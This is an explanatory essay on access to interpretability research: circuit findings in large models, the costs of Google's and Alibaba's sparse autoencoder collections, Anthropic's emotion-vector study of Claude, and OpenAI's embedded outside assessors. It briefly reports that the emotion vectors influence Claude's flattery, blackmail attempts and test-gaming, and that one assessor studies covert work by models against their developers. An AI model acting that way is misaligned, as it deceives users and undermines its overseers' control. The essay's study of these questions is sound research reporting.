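Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, but the usual methods still worked on it. The team found 45 components, 32 of them heads, that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer. Some heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Others, called content gatherers, supply the information about which answer is right. Merullo and colleagues later found heads with a similar role in the much smaller GPT-2 medium, so at least one kind of head appears in both models.

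The team had less success explaining what the letter-copying heads respond to. They suspected these heads track an answer's position in the list, whatever its label. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. Researchers outside the company cannot check the result on the same model.

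Size alone probably does not explain why the smaller models lacked this skill. Lieberum and colleagues thought it appeared only in the large model because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, released two months later, does far better than guessing on the same exam, which supports their explanation. Researchers therefore no longer need a 70-billion-parameter model to study this skill.

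### What holds in current models

The claim that other models solve the name task in steps similar to GPT-2 small's has held up in GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. The claim does not extend to the exact heads or their relative importance.

The broadest test compares the information inside models instead of their attention heads. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied three GPT-2 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each model, Schiffman identified between 16 and 143 directions in total in the activations at the repeated name and the last word. With only these directions left at those two positions, the model still separated right from wrong names almost perfectly, and without them it did little better than chance.

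Schiffman also fitted an equation to each model to predict how a change at the repeated name affects the last word. On average, a model's own equation explained 77% of the effect, and another model's equation explained 60%. This is the best evidence that part of the GPT-2 small result holds in much larger models. But the equations describe how information moves between two places without identifying the components that move it, so they are less detailed than a circuit.

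Using a small model's circuit to predict a larger one's has had limited success. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a method to translate circuits from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 3-billion-parameter one. On the name task, which the method was not trained on, the predicted circuit scored 0.31 for how well it reproduced the larger model's behaviour, compared with 0.25 for a random prediction and 0.28 for a direct search of the larger model. The gains were larger for arithmetic, but the method worked less well between models further apart in size, and much less well on Qwen2.5.

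Circuits are harder to describe in mixture-of-experts models. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model reduced the average probability of selecting its top four experts by 54%. A head in such a model can therefore matter by changing which experts run, and a circuit made only of attention heads would miss that effect.

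None of these studies tests the name circuit in a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A circuit that predicts the next word would explain only one small step of that process. Shao and colleagues note that circuit searches in models above about 8 billion parameters are still rare. Researchers with access to NDIF could run such a search on the DeepSeek R1 reasoning models it hosts.

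## Feature dictionaries published by Google and Alibaba

Circuits such as the one in GPT-2 small show which attention heads carry out a task. Researchers more often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), also called feature dictionaries, to find out which concepts a model represents. Google and Alibaba have published very large free collections of SAEs, each for its own family of open models. Researchers studying other models may still have to train their own.

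### How an SAE learns, and why the cost grows

An SAE consists mainly of two matrices. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n, and most of the strengths come out as zero. The decoder turns the rest back into n numbers, the reconstruction x̂. For Google's first collection, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, adjusted both matrices to minimise

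‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here f(x) is the list of feature strengths, and the penalty counts those above zero. The older ‖a‖₁ penalty adds up the strengths, which also makes active features look weaker than they are. In Google's SAEs, each feature has its own threshold, and any strength below it is set to zero. Alibaba's SAEs keep the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token and drop the others.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The two matrices have 2 × n × M parameters in total, so the compute needed rises in proportion to the length of the activations, the width of the dictionary and the amount of text. It also rises with the number of layers, because each layer needs its own SAE. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the technical report on Alibaba's collection, the SAE for one layer of the model Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers,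 which makes 537 million parameters. The SAEs for all 36 layers have 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

### What Gemma Scope cost

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. It covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Separate SAEs cover the attention heads, the feed-forward block and the residual stream at the layer's output. The release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. It has more than 2,000 SAEs if versions trained with different values of the sparsity penalty λ are counted separately. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

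Lieberum and colleagues put the compute used for Gemma Scope at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree, assuming six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². Both Google DeepMind's percentage and this estimate leave out the compute used by a larger model that helped train Gemma 2 9B.

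Google used its own chips, so what the work would cost anyone else can only be estimated. If an H100 GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the whole collection would take about 44,000 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $90,000 to $175,000, excluding engineers' pay.

Storage could cost more than that. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes, to train many SAEs on the same data. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $450,000 a month.

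Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them, though they note that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure. At the rental prices assumed here, recomputing is cheaper. Activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for 8 billion tokens, take up about 100 tebibytes and would cost $2,200 a month to store. Rerunning the model on the same text would take about 100 GPU-hours, or $200 to $400. An outside team would therefore do better to compute activations during training and then discard them, which removes most of the storage bill. The computing bill is still too high for many university groups, though small for a company that trains large models.

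### The newer collections

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind said it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month.

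Even *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models it covers. CLT features write to later layers as well as their own, so the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and needs 351 matrices, while the largest model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. The researchers reduced the arithmetic by exploiting sparsity, but still had to split the parameters across many chips.

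For the three larger sizes, researchers can trace features with single-layer transcoders, which imitate one feed-forward block at a time. In one example from the 1-billion-parameter chat model, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) accounted for the same share of the influence on the answer with fewer features, so graphs of the larger models are likely to be more cluttered.

Alibaba published Qwen-Scope in 2026, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, two of which are mixture-of-experts models. Each group covers every layer of one model at one setting. Based on the published sizes, the SAEs have about 250 billion parameters in total, roughly a quarter of Gemma Scope 2. All of them are trained on the residual stream between layers, so they do not separate what the attention heads added from what the feed-forward blocks or experts added.

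Alibaba presents the features as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen3 model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by strength, found one for Chinese among the strongest and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. This is a single case that the team chose to illustrate the method.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares these collections with Llama Scope, which researchers outside Meta made for Llama 3.1 8B.

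| Collection | Models | What it reads | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, parts of 27B) | Attention, feed-forward, running list | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | The same, plus several layers at once | Google's own, then public chat prompts |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Running list only | Alibaba's own |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, feed-forward, running list | SlimPajama, a public collection |

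A dictionary is hard to reproduce when its training text is private, and unpublished settings also make it harder to test. Alibaba left unusually large activations out of the training but did not publish the cut-off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to try three cut-offs to measure the quality of six Qwen-Scope SAEs.

Open Source For You adds that heavy computing and storage demands will largely limit the practical use of Gemma Scope 2 to well-funded laboratories. Training such a collection does require those resources, but using one can take far less computing power. *PULSE* (2026), a study of which examples in a prompt help a model most, used ready-made SAEs and ran each experiment on a single consumer graphics card with 24 or 32 GB of memory. Computing the features of nearly 2,000 examples with Gemma 2 2B took less than five minutes. Tracing circuits is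 more demanding, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests narrower dictionaries for it because the computing demands can grow very large on the bigger models.

### What a small team can train

Training a single SAE takes very little compute compared with training a whole collection. The one in *SAEPO* (2026), for Qwen3-1.7B, took 8.1 GPU-hours, or $16 to $32 at the same assumed prices. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 13 minutes on one H100 for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training one SAE on an H100 took about 3 hours with 300 million tokens and 12 hours with 1.5 billion.

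In the last of these studies, training the 16 SAEs for language models took about 84 GPU-hours, but evaluating them at many points during training took 500 to 650. A team that only wants a finished dictionary can skip most of that evaluation.

Small teams can also save money by training SAEs on less text, with some loss of quality. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on three language models, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million activations, the reconstructions were only modestly worse than the reference's, and several other scores barely changed.

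The team also compared the features themselves, pairing each one with its closest counterpart in the reference dictionary and counting the pairs that matched closely. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of close matches was 2% at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same activations well but divide them into different features.

SAEs trained on the same data can also learn substantially different features if they begin from different random starting points, according to earlier research that Ghosh and colleagues cite. A claim that a model has a particular feature may therefore depend on one training run, whether a small team or Google paid for it. A shared dictionary at least lets everyone examine the same feature and dispute its label. Gemma Scope 2 also includes versions of some dictionaries trained from different random starting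 points, so researchers can check whether a feature reappears.

### Whether free dictionaries steer research

Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". A free dictionary is likely to help, because it saves a research group money and weeks of engineering and comes with published evaluations and a website for browsing the features. Teaching also draws researchers to Gemma, since ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, planned to switch its exercises from the first Gemma Scope to the second.

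*LangFIR* (2026), a study of language-specific features, gives direct evidence that the availability of SAEs determines what some teams study. Its method needed ready-made SAEs, so it covered only three models, all from the Gemma and Llama families and all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Both families are English-centric, and the paper leaves open whether its results hold for models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. The team ran models remotely on NDIF, a shared server, but was still limited to models with ready-made SAEs.

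Measuring the effect across the field is harder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 SAE studies published up to October 2026 but did not count how many used each model. They recorded that at least 64 of the studies used or compared existing dictionaries instead of designing a new kind. Many of the results they discuss in detail come from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B, both of which have free collections of dictionaries. They chose these examples to make particular comparisons, so Gemma's share of the field cannot be estimated from them.

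The effect also seems limited to research that uses SAEs. Gemma is not among the three most common model families in the Modelpedia catalogue, which covers many methods. Some teams do train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) appeared before Qwen-Scope, so it trained SAEs for two Qwen3 models using a free library with its default settings. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also trained its own, for the chat versions of Qwen3, which Qwen-Scope does not cover.

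Free dictionaries probably draw SAE research towards Gemma, though nobody has measured by how much. Without them, a group might have studied a smaller, older model or not used SAEs at all. Anyone can download the Google collections, whereas NDIF's free computing requires a US affiliation or collaborator. VinUniversity in Vietnam, for example, funded *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests translation features in Gemma 2 and 3.

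Researchers who depend on a company's published dictionary also depend on that company's continued interest. When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it said it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

### The language of the training text

A dictionary can only learn features that appear often enough in its training text. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same mostly English mix of text as the first Gemma model. To test the SAEs, they replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Of the kinds of text they tried, the SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because the training text was mostly English, but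 they did not train a second set on other languages to check.

Google trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on the same data mix as Gemma 3. It describes Gemma 3 as more multilingual than its predecessors but has not published the share of each language, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the SAEs' training data was in Hindi or Swahili. Google further trained the SAEs for chat models on Gemma's answers to prompts from two public collections. Volunteers wrote the first, OpenAssistant, in 35 languages, with far more text in English and Spanish than in any other language. The second, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million real conversations in over 150 languages, but most are in English.

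A researcher who looks for a feature of Swahili grammar in such a dictionary and finds none has learned little about the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several possible explanations for a failed search, including the training text, the SAE's design and where in the model it reads the activations. Concluding that the model lacks the feature would be biased if the dictionary had been trained on too little Swahili.

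*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers the most direct test of whether the training text matters. Researchers at Saarland University and other German institutions trained two sets of SAEs each for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set used English Wikipedia and the other used Wikipedia in many languages. Both had the same amount of text (2.1 billion tokens), SAE design and training settings, so any consistent difference should come from the languages.

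The team then used the SAEs to change the language a model answered in. For each of 21 languages, it averaged the feature strengths over sentences in that language and subtracted the average over sentences in all the others. It added this difference to the model's features as the model wrote, to push the answer into the chosen language. It asked the model to translate or summarise an English text, giving the instructions in one language while pushing the answer towards another.

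In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better than the English-only ones on every measure reported, including how often the answer was in the right language and how good the translation was. In Llama, the gains were smaller and appeared more in the quality of the text than in the choice of language. English-only training can therefore make a dictionary worse for controlling other languages, by an amount that depends on the model, but the test does not show that features found with an English dictionary are false.

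*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found fewer language-specific features for the languages in the SAEs' training text than for other languages. The training text was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. One possible explanation is that the SAEs had seen enough English to learn separate features for topics and grammar, while text in unfamiliar languages activated features that mostly indicated which language it was. The number of language-specific features is therefore a poor measure of how well a dictionary covers a language. Researchers have also trained CLTs on balanced mixes of languages to study how models process different languages.

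The examples that researchers use to choose features matter as well. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used SAE features from Gemma models to build toxic-comment detectors and tested them in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Detectors trained on examples in the target language did best. Detectors trained on English and applied to another language did moderately worse, as did those that worked on translated comments. All five are major languages, so we cannot infer from these results how large the loss would be for a low-resource one.

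### Whether researchers need the dictionaries

Researchers without a dictionary are at less of a disadvantage if simpler methods work as well as SAEs. Anyone with labelled examples can train a probe on any open model they can run. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues that compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained directly on activations. The SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when only they could draw on a whole text, but it shrank once the ordinary probes could too.

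SAEs did worse still in CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines whether the model answers in the right language and whether it answers the question. Averaged over 32 languages, adding a direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. Asking for the language in an English prompt scored 67.7.

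Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this does not prove the SAE features are at fault, since SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers. That explanation seems weak to me, because the direct method's reported score came from layer 20, one of those five. The comparison also does not rule out the language of the SAEs' training text as a cause.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests favour the other methods by naming the concept in advance. A probe for toxicity requires someone to have thought of toxicity and labelled examples of it. An SAE produces features without labelled examples, and researchers can search them for things they did not expect. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are for finding such unexpected features, and that other methods are better for acting on known concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend a well-tuned probe for a known target and an SAE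 when one set of features can serve many questions.

I find the division convincing, and it means that how much a researcher needs a dictionary depends on the question. A researcher testing whether a model represents grammatical gender can label some sentences and train a probe on a laptop. One who wants to know what else the model represents about a language has no substitute that takes so little compute. Dictionaries are probably most needed for low-resource languages, where labelled examples are scarce, but an SAE trained mostly on English is also least likely to have learned the relevant features for those languages.

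## Research on closed models

Anyone can load Gemma or Qwen and train a feature dictionary for it, but only a company's staff can do this for its closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Some companies show customers the probabilities of output tokens or let them fine-tune the model on their own examples, but customers can't normally record or change activations. Staff can do both, and can also look up the training text and examine copies of the model saved during training.

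In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) measured how far researchers' affiliations determine which models they study. They collected 66 AI safety papers, starting with those from five AI companies and research groups and adding papers that cited them. Of the 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied only models that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used in-house models, 9 used open ones, 2 used a mixture and none relied on a commercial interface alone. The sample exaggerates the companies' share of the field because it starts from their publications.

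Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access was a major factor in which projects they took on. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of words after a user renames them x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled.

### How Anthropic studied emotion concepts in Claude

Language models sometimes seem to react emotionally, for example with frustration at a hard problem. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues asked what inside a model produces these reactions and whether it affects other behaviour. All 16 authors work at Anthropic, and they studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

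The team listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. The prompt forbade using the emotion word or its synonyms. With 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, this came to 205,200 stories. The team then ran the stories through Claude and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

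v(e) = m(e) − m

where m(e) is the average activation over the stories about e, and m is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. To remove other patterns unrelated to emotion, the team recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and took those directions out of every vector.

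Several checks suggested that the vectors capture meaning. The logit lens showed that the "desperate" vector raises the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt". In another test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion activations changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

The team next tested whether the vectors affect Claude's choices. It wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. It then converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

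To test whether the vectors influence the choice or only correlate with it, the team added a vector to the activations on half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely followed the earlier correlations (r = 0.85).

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often Claude flatters users, attempts blackmail or games a test instead of doing the task. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the results do not imply that Claude feels anything.

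| Step | What it requires | Could an outsider repeat it on Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the stories | Claude's answers | Yes, using Anthropic's prompt |
| Compute the vectors | Claude's activations | No |
| Compare the vectors with human ratings | The vectors | Only if Anthropic shared them |
| Rank the activities | Claude's choices | Roughly, by asking each question many times |
| Add a vector and measure the effect | The ability to change activations | No |

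### Repeating the study on open models

The closest replication is *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, by Hollowell (2026) of the University of North Carolina. Anthropic had not released its stories or neutral dialogues, so Hollowell had Claude write another 205,200 stories and recreated the dialogues. Hollowell ran the stories through Google's Gemma 2 27B on a single 80 GB GPU, keeping every setting that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic had said that it read Claude's activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, but not how many layers the model has.

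In both models, the vectors differ most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. This direction accounts for 26.7% of the variation in Gemma and about 27% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of 45 emotions is 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. With so few emotions, that difference could be due to chance.

The second direction runs from calm to agitated emotions, and its correlations are almost identical (0.67 and 0.66). But in Gemma it appears as a separate direction only in the later layers and only when the analysis includes all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

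Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller open models. The correlation for pleasantness reached 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These are the highest values across all layers, so they look slightly better than results from one layer chosen in advance. The correlation for agitation reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but stayed below 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Claude wrote all of Hollowell's stories, so the shared author may explain part of the close match between Gemma and Claude.

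Hollowell also found a reason to be careful with examples of text that activates a vector. In a collection of 47,274 documents, 90 of the 171 vectors peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Among each vector's most strongly activating documents, 148 contained the emotion word itself, but the peak fell on that word in only 9. The surrounding passages generally fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at marking the exact word responsible.

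A more basic objection is that such vectors may reflect word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Given 12 possible emotions, averaging the vectors of the words in a story was enough to identify the story's emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. This worked on new topics and without the emotion word. Reading an emotion from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model represents emotion in any deeper sense.

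Hollowell's results suggest that word associations explain part of the pattern. In Gemma's token lists before the first layer, the correlation was already 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for agitation, so the layers must add the rest. Word associations are also a poor explanation for the Tylenol result, because changing one number barely alters the average of the words.

They can't explain the effect of adding a vector to Claude's activations either, so that experiment is the most important one to repeat, but Hollowell left it out. *Gemotions*, a project on Google's Gemma 4 31B, includes experiments of this kind, so outsiders can run them on an open model. But results from Gemma can't confirm that the vectors change how often Claude attempts blackmail.

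### What companies share, and a proposal for more

Outside researchers mostly get methods and tools. Anthropic described the emotion study in enough detail for Hollowell to repeat much of it. It also published its circuit-tracing method, which its staff have used to study how Claude processes different languages. The open library Circuit Tracer applies the method to a few small open models, and anyone can browse features on Neuronpedia. Outsiders still cannot use any of this to trace a new prompt through Claude.

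A fully open model allows more than these tools do. The American research institute Ai2 publishes its models' weights, along with the data and code for the later stages of their training. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

Bucknall and Trager propose a compromise called structured access, in which a company keeps the weights but lets researchers use the model in specific ways through a controlled interface. They distinguish five kinds of access: sampling answers, further training (fine-tuning), inspecting the internals, modifying them, and background material such as training data. Different research areas need different combinations of these.

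| Research area | Access it depends on most |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Many answers, some fine-tuning, versions of different sizes |
| Alignment | Fine-tuning, related versions of the model, details of its design and training |
| Robustness | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, gradients |
| Interpretability | Reading and changing both activations and weights |

One proposal is for companies to build a "research API", an interface that gives researchers more functions than customers get. Its core features would be output probabilities, fine-tuning, related versions of a model, more information about each version, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat the research.

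That list leaves out activations, so although the proposed interface would help researchers in the first three areas, it would not have let an outsider repeat the emotion study on Claude. There was a reason for the omission in 2023, when the researchers interviewed considered interpretability too immature to use on the largest models. The emotion study has since applied a fairly simple method to a frontier model, so that reason is now weaker.

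Safety and commercial secrecy are stronger reasons to restrict access. Bucknall and Trager warn that disclosing even a model's size can give competitors a target, and that more capable models could help people do serious harm. They suggest giving more sensitive access only to trusted researchers who sign confidentiality agreements, and having an independent board decide on each project.

The interviewees disagreed about whether a company could allow interpretability experiments while hiding the numbers inside the model. One thought a server could run activation patching and return only a map of where the effects are. Another expected any such service to reveal a lot about the model's design. NDIF already runs experiments remotely on open models, but it doesn't need to keep their design secret.

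### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because serious problems can arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessments, including time to fix problems before publication.

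On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each assignment.

| Assessor | What it will study | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring systems, some staff |
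| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from saved versions, training transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

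Of these descriptions, only Goodfire's mentions analysing model internals, which would normally mean activations. None includes a promise that an assessor may inspect or copy the weights. OpenAI lists "model checkpoints", which are saved copies of the weights, among the resources it shares, but METR describes sampling from checkpoints, which means reading the answers they produce.

Transluce also does interpretability research, but its pilot with OpenAI concerns behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December 2026, with access to raw chains of thought. These are the text a model writes as it reasons before answering, not its activations. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report publicly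 which requests OpenAI refuses.

OpenAI can also limit what the assessors publish. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also explain the limits of its work in public, so readers will know that something is missing, though not what it is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls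 this right an essential part of the agreement.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the groups assessing OpenAI have very narrow access. She said that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

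Goodfire, the one assessor that clearly works on model internals, is also the least independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and workspace.

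### When a company studies its own product

Companies have a conflict of interest when they study their own models. In Anthropic's study of "functional emotions" in Claude, employees of the company that sells the model chose the question, the behaviours to test and the term itself. Another team might have started with word associations and asked how much they left unexplained. Outsiders can argue for that approach, but they can't run the experiment on Claude.

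The emotion study links the vectors to blackmail and cheating by Anthropic's own product and warns against concluding that Claude has feelings. This is some evidence of candour, but readers can't tell which other questions the staff considered or whether any results went unpublished.

One defence of company research is that only insiders can study the strongest models. This is convincing for behaviour that weaker models do not show, and seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned such abilities. It is less convincing for how a model arranges emotions, since van der Ben and colleagues found the main direction in a model with only 8 billion parameters.

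Companies can also argue that secrecy protects their models from theft. This is a good reason not to publish the weights, since anyone who obtained them could run the model without the company's safeguards. It is a weaker reason to refuse supervised experiments. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The risk of theft also does not explain why Anthropic withheld the emotion stories, since Hollowell could get Claude to write an equivalent set.

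The best defence of research on closed models is that outsiders can check a company's methods on open ones. They have done so here, and the main direction appeared in all three open models, so Anthropic's framing does not seem to have distorted that finding. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's account of the effects on Claude's behaviour. An outside team could check those effects without a copy of the weights if Anthropic let it add vectors it chose to Claude's activations and publish the results, whatever they were.

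## Training programmes and where their researchers come from

Free models and tools are of little use to someone who has not learned the methods. Some people learn interpretability during a doctorate. Others take short non-profit programmes funded by donors who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Two of the best known, ARENA and MATS, take place in London and in Berkeley, California, so someone's home country and passport can affect whether they join the field.

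### From an introductory course to a job

A programmer in Cape Town who wants to become an interpretability researcher does not have to travel for the first step. AI Safety South Africa, a local non-profit, has hosted two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a funding request on Manifund, where projects look for donors.

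The next step could be ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a full-time course in the programming skills that AI safety research requires. Some ARENA graduates go on to MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), where each participant does a research project with an experienced mentor. The figures below come from ARENA's report on its eighth round and from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* and *Frequently asked questions*.

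| | ARENA, summer 2026 | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Place | London | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote |
| Length | Five weeks, the first optional | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months |
| Stipend | None listed | $19,200 |
| Compute | Provided, but no budget given | $24,000, or more on technical tracks |
| Other support | Housing and meals | Housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Applications | 571 | 2,203 for summer 2026 |
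| Places | 27 people started | 126 offers for summer 2026 |

ARENA spends one week on interpretability, covering the TransformerLens library, the name circuit in GPT-2 small, probes and sparse autoencoders. On average, participants rated their skill in the subject at 3.7 out of 10 before the programme and 6.3 afterwards. Most already had research experience. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked in AI safety.

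It is hard to tell how much ARENA helps people find jobs. Six participants had a full-time AI safety position lined up by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them because of contacts they made during the five-week course.

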